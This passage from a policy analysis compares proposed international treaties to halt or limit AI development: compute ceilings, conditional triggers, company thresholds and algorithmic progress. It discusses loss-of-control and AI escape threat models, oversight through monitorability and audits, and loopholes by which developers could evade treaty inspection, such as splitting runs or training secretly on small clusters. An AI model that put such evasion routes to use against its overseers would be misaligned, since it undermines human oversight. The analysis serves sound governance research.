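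The draft by Scher and colleagues also defines a training run broadly, to include reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and any other process that adjusts a model's weights. But the definition does not expressly add together separate runs on the same model. A developer could train a model in ten sessions of 9×10^21 FLOP, each just below the Monitored Threshold, and argue that none of them needed approval. The total would be 9×10^22 FLOP, nine times the level that triggers inspection. A clause that adds up all the training in a model's history would close this gap.

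In the technical appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre counts every computation that could have affected the result, including the preparation of the data. If an older model wrote some of the training data, the computation behind that model also counts, and so on back through earlier models. The count stops where a person has significantly changed the input.

Aguirre's rule would limit self-improvement when each new model learns from data written by the one before. Each generation inherits the compute of its predecessors, so a long chain of models would eventually use up the allowance even if every run was small. The usual count starts again from zero with each generation, which may then use the full allowance. A developer could restart the count under Aguirre's rule by having people rework the data, but a regulator would then have to decide how much rework is significant, which raises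 the same difficulty as deciding what makes an AI's role in research "major".

Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check each monitored run against a list of approved techniques, including ways of generating data, rather than add the older model's compute to the newer one's total. This addresses the problem for runs above 10^22 FLOP, which inspectors see. Below that level, a developer could use a powerful existing model as a teacher without anyone knowing.

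### From chips to FLOP

A ceiling on total FLOP only works if inspectors can connect it to hardware. The connection is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) say the main limits are the speed of memory and of the links between chips. They think these measures are too complicated to use as a legal trigger, but useful in an investigation.

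An Nvidia H100 can perform about 2×10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then deliver

16 × 2×10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6×10^16 FLOP per second.

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes 625,000 seconds, or a little over a week. The Strict Threshold is a hundred times higher, and reaching it takes about two years. The same calculation works for larger clusters if they sustain 50 per cent utilisation.

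| Training compute (FLOP) | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 17 hours | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 10^22 | 7 days | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10^23 | 10 weeks | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10^25 | 20 years | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 10^27 | 2,000 years | 32 years | 4 months |

The first column shows why Scher and colleagues let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own one. Its owner could cross the Monitored Threshold in a week, but would have to train without interruption for two years to cross the Strict Threshold. MIRI considers a run of that length unprecedented and thinks someone might notice it. The chip limit and the training limit therefore support each other, because a developer in a hurry needs more chips than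 the agreement allows outside monitored sites.

The fit is looser for the intermediate levels. An owner who ignored the rules and ran 16 H100s for a year would reach 5×10^23 FLOP, half the Strict Threshold and fifty times the level that requires inspectors. The post-training limit is even easier to break, since the same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in only ten weeks. MIRI concedes that authorities probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

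The time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP also depends on the number format. An H100 runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so the two years become four. Some newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers. The draft measures a chip's power as its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers, so a cluster of these chips could count as 16 H100-equivalents while performing twice as many operations per second as 16 H100s do with 8-bit numbers. If developers learned to train good models with 4-bit numbers, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in one year.

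The hardware offers no protection at large data centres, because a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the Strict Threshold in about three hours. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to approve a run before it begins and to have continuous access to the chips.

### Why the drafters chose these numbers

MIRI has explained its compute ceiling most fully. Its researchers would rather limit capability than compute, if anyone could measure capability before training. They also say nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. They compare the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is, and who ought to brake.

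A very low ceiling would be the safest, but it would also sacrifice the most benefits from AI. MIRI wants people to have the most advanced AI they can without a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. It chose 10^24 FLOP because that is a little below the compute used to train some models that were near the frontier in 2025, none of which its researchers considered dangerous in the relevant sense. A training run of that size would cost about a million dollars.

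MIRI also considered how long a treaty takes, and imagines the agreement taking effect after one or two years. If the threefold yearly gain continued for two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce what takes 9×10^24 FLOP today, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used. The gap MIRI left between its limit and the models of 2025 could therefore close before the ban began.

The ceiling also depends on what negotiators want to prevent. Someone who worries mainly about unemployment might want no model to surpass those that already exist, because even a small improvement could eliminate many jobs. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and hopes that the danger begins well above today's models. It recommends a ceiling below the frontier only because it does not know how far above them the danger begins.

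Scher and colleagues chose the Monitored Threshold for more practical reasons. They wanted it high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and they report that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed innocuous. The wide band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also help inspectors keep up with the science. If models in that band became more capable from one year to the next, someone might still be improving algorithms in secret, and the technical body could lower the thresholds.

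MIRI admits that both levels are a gamble. It is betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods known before the agreement, and that illicit research will not discover methods that make 10^22 FLOP enough. One commenter on MIRI's explanation thinks that even 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which a single H100 can perform in about a day. No government could enforce a limit that low, and the commenter wants a plan that does not depend on one. This objection applies to every ceiling in the table. If the commenter is right, a treaty would have to rely on its limits on research.

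A higher ceiling would be easier to monitor. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips. Both would take about twelve days, but the larger one needs a huge building and a great deal of electricity. MIRI gave this little weight and chose a lower ceiling because it seemed safer.

Scher and colleagues also defend the use of a fixed number by citing older treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and a specific number leaves less room for disputes over wording. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as precedent for a limit below what countries already have, since the parties had to scrap dozens of large warships. These precedents support having a fixed limit more than they support the particular number chosen, because naval officers knew what a ship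 of a given size could do, while nobody can say what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will be able to do in a few years. MIRI's draft is also less strict than the naval treaty, because existing models above the limit would stay in use.

The other drafters say less about their numbers. Miotti calls both of his treaty's levels "imperfect proxies" for capability and expects states to revise them. Bilge's ban begins just above the estimated training compute of GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, which suggests that he meant to stop growth at about that size. PauseAI refers to GPT-4 explicitly. ControlAI's training licence begins at a figure the European Union had already put into law, so a government that adopted it would be using a familiar level. *Keep the Future Human* presents Aguirre's cap as a starting point, which an agency could lower as algorithms improve or raise if larger models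 turned out to be safe.

The power to change a threshold could matter more than its initial value. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and either can block approval. A threshold changed in response to a sudden advance could therefore revert a month later because one government objected.

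### The missing evidence about automated research

Drafters based the compute ceilings on the size of existing models, laws already in force and what inspectors could observe, rather than on evidence about when models begin to automate AI research.

MIRI explains why scaling laws, the usual forecasting method, do not help predict whether a model could automate research. Scaling laws are formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. A company can train a few small models and use the formula to estimate the error of a large one. But the error measures only how well the model predicts text. To forecast automated research, someone would have to show that a certain error or test score corresponds to the ability to do a researcher's job. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving fast. MIRI thinks such forecasts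 might become reliable during a halt, if the halt stopped progress on algorithms and data.

A more direct approach would be to compare models by training compute and by how much research they can do, but the evidence on each comes from different models. Open developers publish enough for outsiders to estimate compute, while the best information on AI doing research comes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not publish the compute of their latest models. If these companies gave regulators those figures, even in confidence, negotiators could at least see how research ability had grown with training compute at one company. Until then, negotiators could defend a ceiling as cautious but could not show that it is just below the level of compute at which models become dangerous.

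Models from 2025 provide a rough check on how cautious the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP is. Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the threshold, and did not replace a research team. But DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier, took only four or five times the threshold. The safety margin is therefore much smaller when measured against the most efficient models, which a developer trying to do as much as possible under a ceiling would copy.

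MIRI also wrote its explanation when it had seen only anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up research inside companies. The surveys and company figures from 2026 are more substantial, though they do not yet show a self-sustaining acceleration. They make it harder to assume that the danger begins far above the largest existing models, which weakens the case for a cap as high as Aguirre's. They are little help in judging whether 10^24 is low enough, because the models involved were probably much larger.

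### Compute as a measure of danger

Scholefield and colleagues trace the objection that scaling laws are not scientific laws to the computer scientist Sara Hooker, and report that critics who share this view want thresholds that combine several measures. The models in the table support the objection. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, is more capable but used about a seventh of the training compute. A regulator who went by compute alone would have been more worried about GPT-4, the less capable model.

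Reasoning models, which work through many steps before answering, have made the problem worse. Developers usually create them by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model. Critics argue that most AI regulation still assumes that capability comes mainly from ever larger initial training runs, and that reasoning models have undermined this assumption. A modest amount of post-training can add a great deal of ability. The finished model also performs better when it uses more computation to answer. This computation is inference, so limits on training don't cover it.

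A well-written threshold can deal with part of this. Drafters disagree about whether to count only initial training or post-training as well, and Scher and colleagues count both. Their post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would probably have prevented DeepSeek from turning V3 into the reasoning model R1. The two models' totals differ by about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit, although both figures are rounded and the true difference could be considerably smaller. But the limit will only keep working if such a conversion continues to require a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues see reasoning models as an early sign that large training runs may be becoming less important. They expect their agreement to be sufficient if governments adopt it soon, but are less sure that it would be later.

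Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler describe training compute as an "initial filter" that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. They find the alternatives harder to use. A model's architecture is difficult to express as a number, and there is no standard measure of data quality. The number of weights rises and falls with compute but is harder for an outsider to check, as Miotti and colleagues also note in *A Narrow Path*. Heim and Koessler would update the thresholds as often as every couple of months, whereas the conference in the 2023 treaty would meet once a year.

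Another argument for compute thresholds is that they can cover dangers nobody has thought of. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, including Heim, expect more capable models to have dangerous abilities that existing models have not shown (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2024). Unlike a test, a compute threshold does not require anyone to list those abilities in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute for the same reason, but they would use tests to keep the number up to date. Regulators would lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model. They would also keep a large safety margin, because the tests are imprecise.

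These arguments are stronger for a filter than for a ban, because a developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter loses only some time and money on an audit, while a ban means nobody gets the model. Heim and Koessler's case therefore fits the EU's law and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty better than it fits MIRI's draft, which would forbid a large model without looking at what it can do. To justify the ban, Scher and colleagues need the further premise that testing would come too late or miss the danger. Someone who trusts the tests more than they do can accept compute as a filter and still reject the Strict Threshold.

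Whether a compute threshold serves as a filter or a ban, a dangerous model can also fall below it. This is a serious possibility for automated research, because a computer can often check the results of programming and running experiments, so reinforcement learning works well on these tasks. A developer who wanted an AI researcher would probably train the best existing model further on such tasks rather than build a new one. The post-training limit would then matter more than the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. It is also easier to break, since 16 H100s running unnoticed for ten weeks would be enough.

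## Conditional treaties: what would trigger a halt and who would decide

Under a conditional treaty, states promise in advance to halt if a stated condition, the trigger, is met. Until then, companies may keep building larger models. A ban on training above a compute ceiling, by contrast, applies from the day a treaty takes effect, whatever models can do at that point. Conditional treaties extend the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists recommended in 2024, in which a company or government names a dangerous capability and promises what it will do if a model turns out to have it.

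### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty step by step

The Existential Risk Observatory proposed the treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues worked out its provisions the following year. States would sign before anyone had built a model that needed to be stopped. The United States and China would have to join for the treaty to work, and ideally it would cover military and government models as well as commercial ones.

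Under Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, national AI safety institutes would then choose a compute threshold, decide which computation counts towards it, and revise it over time. The institutes could also add other measures. Unlike several earlier proposals, this one makes no exception for an international laboratory.

Once a model passed the threshold, its developer would face audits of the model, the company's information security and its governance. Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Accredited private firms could do the other two audits. They would check whether an outsider could steal the weights or code, and whether the company has sound procedures for managing risk and staff who take them seriously. Scholefield and colleagues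 borrow the governance audit from industries such as nuclear power, where international inspectors read documents and interview employees to gauge how well they understand the dangers.

The institutes could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies what could go wrong and gives evidence that the risk stays below a set level. If the institutes then judge the model's risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty must make sure its development stops.

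This pause is narrower than the one originally proposed in 2024, under which signatories would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. In the version by Scholefield and colleagues, the pause applies to the model that the institutes have judged. A competitor with a similar model could continue until its own audit, and the paused model's developer could still use an older model for research. Scholefield and colleagues also set no length for the pause and no criteria for ending it.

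### What would count as an unacceptable risk

Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", but in the next sentence they require a pause if the institutes determine that a model does pose one. These are different standards. If testers find nothing alarming but do not trust their tests enough to call the model safe, the developer has failed to convince them, but they have not determined that the model is dangerous. Many advanced models would probably fall into this gap, because testers cannot yet certify that any model is safe.

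The two standards reflect a dispute over who has the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous. Righetti recommends starting from a test result that would persuade them to pause development, then working backwards to a practical test. Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove safety, as other high-risk industries do, although they admit that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), also calls on developers to show domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing, one of which concerns self-improvement.

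Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, an unacceptable risk can come from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. Automated AI research does not trigger a halt by itself. An institute could treat it as a warning sign, since the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, lists AI development among the capabilities associated with loss of control. But if an institute found that a company supervised the AI systems doing its research well, it could let the work continue, however fast progress became.

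The treaty also leaves out some consequences of automated research that don't involve losing control of AI. The Existential Risk Observatory says its proposal does not yet cover mass unemployment, extreme inequality or the geopolitical dangers of a superintelligence that does what its owner wants. If one country automated AI research and built a perfectly obedient system far ahead of everyone else's, the trigger might never apply.

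A numerical limit on risk would make the judgement look more precise. In 2024 the proposers suggested that a developer could go ahead if it showed that the chance of losing control was below about one in 50,000 a year, which they described as the level society accepts for nuclear reactors. As an example of a quantified limit, Scholefield and colleagues cite a looser American goal for reactors, a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable rates for the ways an AI model might escape control, so two competent institutes could produce very different numbers for the same model.

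The treaty has no rule for settling such a disagreement. An institute may be able to run its most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. In practice, the American institute would judge American companies and a Chinese body would judge Chinese ones, each under a government that might not want to stop its own leading developer. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, and researchers had identified five organisations that shared its functions. A treaty would have to specify which of these organisations decides, and whether one institute's finding is enough to stop a model that the others consider safe.

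### Other proposals for a trigger

A proposal posted on an online forum would tie the halt to rapid self-improvement. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month at the start of an intelligence explosion, meaning a speed-up in technology comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A panel of leading experts would decide whether the explosion had begun, using technical benchmarks, figures on AI investment and economic statistics as guidelines.

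During that month, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI and on the problems that very fast progress could bring, such as new weapons and claims to resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused in a way that outsiders could verify. The convention could extend the pause if it needed more time.

The proposal puts the trigger late enough for politicians to see that something extraordinary is happening, but early enough that AI cannot yet take over and no country is far more powerful than the rest. There may be no moment that meets both conditions. If progress went from unusual to overwhelming in a few weeks, the panel might still be studying the benchmarks when the danger arrived. The plan also assumes that the United States leads by more than a month, since a smaller lead would make pausing risky for it. One reader worried that everyone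 would wait for an intelligence explosion that never comes and neglect the dangers of gradual progress.

In September 2026, two public appeals asked governments to agree on thresholds. One of them, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), also signed by the Existential Risk Observatory, calls for limits on recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. It objects that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and asks governments to use those limits to establish one common threshold that independent bodies can verify. It also calls for developers to demonstrate the safety of models they use only internally, which is where automated research would happen. The statement doesn't word the common threshold, so governments would first have to reconcile the companies' limits.

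The other appeal came from heads of state and government and other senior officials. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, they ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, where governments would still have to negotiate a response. The call does not mention self-improvement or say which capabilities should have thresholds.

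Even that institution faces resistance from the United States, the country with the most AI development to halt. The US government told the UN Security Council on 23 September that it opposed a global regulatory body, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The White House adviser Michael Kratsios urged governments to build up their own expertise instead. A network of national institutes would fit this position better than a central authority, but it would also leave each government free to protect its own companies.

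### The companies' own limits

AI companies already have policies that link certain capabilities to extra precautions. Scholefield and colleagues refer to a list of dangerous capabilities that includes AI development. They report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI test for some of the capabilities on the list and mention such capabilities in their risk policies. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, names AI self-improvement as a risk area, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

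A recent case from a different risk area, cyberattacks, shows how such a limit works. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. While it continued testing, it paused activities with Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level, which means that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

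OpenAI's decision to act before it was certain would be a useful precedent for a treaty. An institute could order a temporary halt when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, then use the time to investigate. But OpenAI responded to the final result by requiring stronger safeguards for release, not by abandoning the model. If governments adopted a company's threshold along with the company's response, the treaty would require precautions but not a halt.

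The company can also change its policy. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed levels set largely in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Updating an old document may be reasonable, but a treaty could not depend on a threshold that the regulated company can rewrite as it gets close. Governments would have to copy the wording into the treaty and control later amendments.

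In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that all companies could share. He wants common limits based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all tokens,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for later models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

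Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it falls when developers find better algorithms, even if they use the same number of chips. It would also apply "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", in Pachocki's words, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, so an inspector would not have to work out whether people or AI agents had made the improvement. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

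However, he concedes that perplexity does not measure gains from reasoning, which can greatly improve a model without making it better at predicting text. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have permitted nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.2, including the reasoning models. This is a serious weakness in a limit meant to restrict automated research, which may depend mainly on post-training.

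Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, since each company uses its own test data and way of dividing text into tokens. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that near this minimum, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in ability. If he is right, a treaty that lowered its limit in equal steps could allow a much larger gain in ability in the last step than in the first.

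Pachocki would have developers stop at the limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a certain milestone. His proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A later statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, focuses the first test on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. It accepts that applying the standards will take some judgement but does not say who would decide.

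Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to write two further triggers into law. In a 30 November essay, described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The other trigger, which is closer to a conditional halt, would let the authorities block a model's training or operation if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

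The waiting period would slow a self-improvement loop without requiring anyone to prove that one exists. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a series of models, each helping to build the next, to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait would limit it to about six. The 14-day wait in Anthropic's own trial would allow 26. However, the older model could keep doing research during the wait, and a company might release many small improvements and argue that none made a significantly more capable model.

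| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Unacceptable risk from a model above a compute threshold | AI safety institutes | States stop development of that model |
| One-month pause | Start of an intelligence explosion | Expert panel | The United States pauses and hosts a convention |
| AI Safety Connect | Common threshold for self-improvement | Independent authority, still to be created | Limits until self-improvement is safe |
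| Heads of government | Capability thresholds, not yet specified | International institution, still to be created | States meet |
| Pachocki | Limit based on perplexity and other measures | Not specified | Developers stop until monitoring improves |
| Amodei, waiting period | A significantly more capable model | Automatic, once a model counts as significantly more capable | 60 to 90 days before it may improve other models |
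| Amodei, power to block | Capability passes a limit and safeguards lag behind | Public authorities | No further training or operation |

### How long it would take to detect a speed-up

A treaty aimed at automated research could use the speed of progress as its trigger. For example, states could agree to halt when AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Checking whether this has happened takes several measurements, some of which are slow.

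The states first need a normal pace of progress for comparison. If algorithms ordinarily become three times as efficient each year, a doubled pace means two years' gains in one, or a ninefold improvement. But published estimates of the normal pace differ so widely that a ninefold gain could be an alarming acceleration by one method and unremarkable by another. Negotiators would have to choose the method and the baseline before they signed, or each country could later choose whichever suited it.

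The next difficulty is measuring how much of the speed-up AI has caused. OpenAI has published some of the necessary data, summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's AI agents did less work than its human researchers in June 2026, but a later figure was 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and OpenAI noted that this rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and a greater supply of computing power. An inspector who saw only the record would not know how much of the rise came from the agents and how much from the extra computing power.

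These figures also measure effort and activity, not progress. A researcher who runs twice as many experiments may learn little more from them, and Help Net Security reports that agents rarely did the high-level planning. Even if productivity is used as a proxy for the pace of progress, the 2026 surveys give conflicting answers. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would already have set off the trigger, but most of the range in METR's survey would not have.

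An experiment could give a better answer. Following Righetti's advice to work backwards from persuasive evidence, an institute could ask a company to give AI agents to randomly chosen research teams, withhold them from the others, and compare the results. If every team had the same number of chips, this would separate the effect of the agents from that of extra chips. But teams share code and discoveries, so the teams without agents would still benefit from the agents' work. A good result on a few weeks' work also might not mean faster progress for the whole company, because the parts of research that AI cannot do may hold up the rest.

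Only the companies have the records needed for any of these measurements. OpenAI has called for AI companies to be legally required to publish their progress towards self-improvement. Under a treaty, safety institutes would need comparable records from every leading developer, since a company could otherwise hide an acceleration by reporting work done by AI agents as work done by its employees.

The institutes would reach an answer late even if everyone cooperated. Cunningham and colleagues expect some bursts of progress to fade, so a careful treaty would require the faster pace to last. Suppose it must last six months, and the institutes then need three months to collect the records, check them and agree. The table shows how far algorithms would improve by the end of those nine months, starting from the ordinary threefold rate.

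| Months since the speed-up began | Gain at the ordinary pace | Gain at the doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 6 | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 9 | 2.3-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 12 | 3-fold | 9-fold |

By the time the halt began, the field would have made 18 months of ordinary progress in nine months, and a training run would need less than a fifth of the compute it needed at the start. If the pace doubled again after six months, the field would make two years of progress in those nine months. The delay would do the most harm in the case the treaty is meant to prevent, since a self-sustaining loop would keep getting faster while the institutes waited for proof. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development (2025)* likewise warns that if AI development speeds up, governments may not recognise new weapons or cyber threats in time to respond.

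Negotiators could choose an earlier sign, such as agents that complete most research projects without help. That would be weaker evidence of an acceleration, so it would carry a greater risk of halting unnecessarily.

### Halting now or halting on a condition

MIRI's researchers would halt development without waiting for a trigger. They think dangerous capabilities are too hard to predict, so if a treaty lets development continue until a trigger is met, it could already have gone too far by then. One critic of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope that everyone could stop there.

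The evidence on predicting capabilities mostly supports MIRI. In a comment quoted by thezvi, AI researcher and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which of OpenAI's perplexity scores. A company may therefore create a dangerous model in the same training run that reveals the danger. A pause would then stop further development, but the weights would already exist and someone could steal them.

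The proposers of a conditional treaty warned in 2024 that another breakthrough like the transformer could lead to AGI within a few months of training. They concluded that states should sign early, so that arrangements for a halt are in place before they are needed. They thought an immediate halt was politically unrealistic while many people believed the danger was decades away or imaginary.

A government that believes AI will never escape control can sign a conditional treaty without expecting to give anything up, and if it is right, its companies never have to stop. Such governments might even accept a stricter halt than they otherwise would, because they do not expect it ever to apply to them. MIRI's draft, by contrast, requires everyone to forgo larger models from the start, along with any benefits those models would have brought if they had proved harmless.

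A conditional treaty demands less at first than an immediate halt, but developers would still have to pay for audits and cloud providers would have to report how much compute their customers use, whether or not the danger came. A state that signed because it never expected to have to halt may refuse when the trigger is met, and by then it might have much more to gain from refusing. A country whose laboratories had just automated AI research, for example, would have to give up its largest advantage as soon as it gained it. Under MIRI's approach, countries would halt earlier, when none has such a lead, but a halt is harder to justify to voters before anything has happened.

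Much of the disagreement comes down to time. A conditional halt works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time from the first detectable sign to the danger.

In the example of a doubled pace, the first two terms alone take nine months. The institutes would have time to act if a runaway takes a few years, the slow end of the range that Scher and colleagues expect, but not if it takes only months. A waiting period like Amodei's shortens the left side by removing most of the decision time, and a halt whenever testers cannot rule out a danger would shorten it too.

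That second remedy would bring the two camps much closer together. If safety institutes must be convinced that a model is safe, and nobody can currently provide convincing evidence, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would pause every model above its compute threshold as soon as the first audits ended. It would then work much like MIRI's ban, at whatever level the institutes had chosen. If the institutes must instead establish that a model is dangerous, development would continue in every uncertain case, and MIRI's objection would apply in full.

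## Limits on research into better AI algorithms

A compute ceiling limits only the number of operations in a training run, so people can still look for methods that produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. They call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make a halt last.

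### How quickly a fixed ceiling weakens

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. A developer who trains a model at the ceiling C after t years then gets the same result as a run of

C × g^t

with today's methods. Take MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a threefold yearly gain. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the threshold, and 3^t reaches 20 after about 2.7 years. Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, 500 times the threshold, which corresponds to about 5.7 years. If g is 6, the two periods shrink to about 1.7 and 3.5 years.

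These figures compare the sizes of training runs, not the finished models. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match the original GPT-4 by the end of 2025. The formula predicts a stronger model, as good as one that a developer could train today with GPT-4's compute.

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the models' size, amount of training data and score at predicting text, with an added term for the year. They counted any improvement that size and data could not explain as algorithmic progress. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. The 95 per cent confidence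 interval is wide, running from about 5 months (a 5.3-fold gain a year) to 14 months (1.8-fold). The estimate probably understates the total gain, because it leaves out post-training and techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Over the same period, growth in compute contributed even more to performance than better algorithms did, so a ceiling on compute would remove the larger cause of progress even if research continued.

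Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind have since measured progress in finished models, whose scores reflect post-training as well as the main training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. It assumes that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a test's difficulty, with a gap of zero giving 50 per cent. This makes it possible to compare models that were never run on the same test. The paper describes its estimates of algorithmic progress as "higher, but broadly consistent with prior work". A sixfold gain is about twice the older estimate and well within the range of 1.5 to 10 that Cunningham and colleagues list.

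A much higher number comes from MIRI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 a year. The highest is Aaron Scher's estimate of catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute that later developers need to match an existing result. Those developers know the result is possible and can often train on a stronger model's answers. Catch-up progress would matter a great deal just after a ceiling took effect, because stronger models would already exist for developers to copy. It might slow once they had caught up and no one was allowed to train anything better.

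| Yearly gain (g) | Basis | Years until a 10^24 run equals one of GPT-4's size | Years until it equals one of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Small models, main training run only, in Cunningham and colleagues | 7.4 | 15.3 |
| 1.8 | Slow end of the interval in Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| 3 | Rate used by Scher and colleagues | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5.3 | Fast end of the interval in Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
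| 6 | Twice the rate used by Scher and colleagues | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 60 | Highest estimate cited by Barnett | 0.7 | 1.5 |

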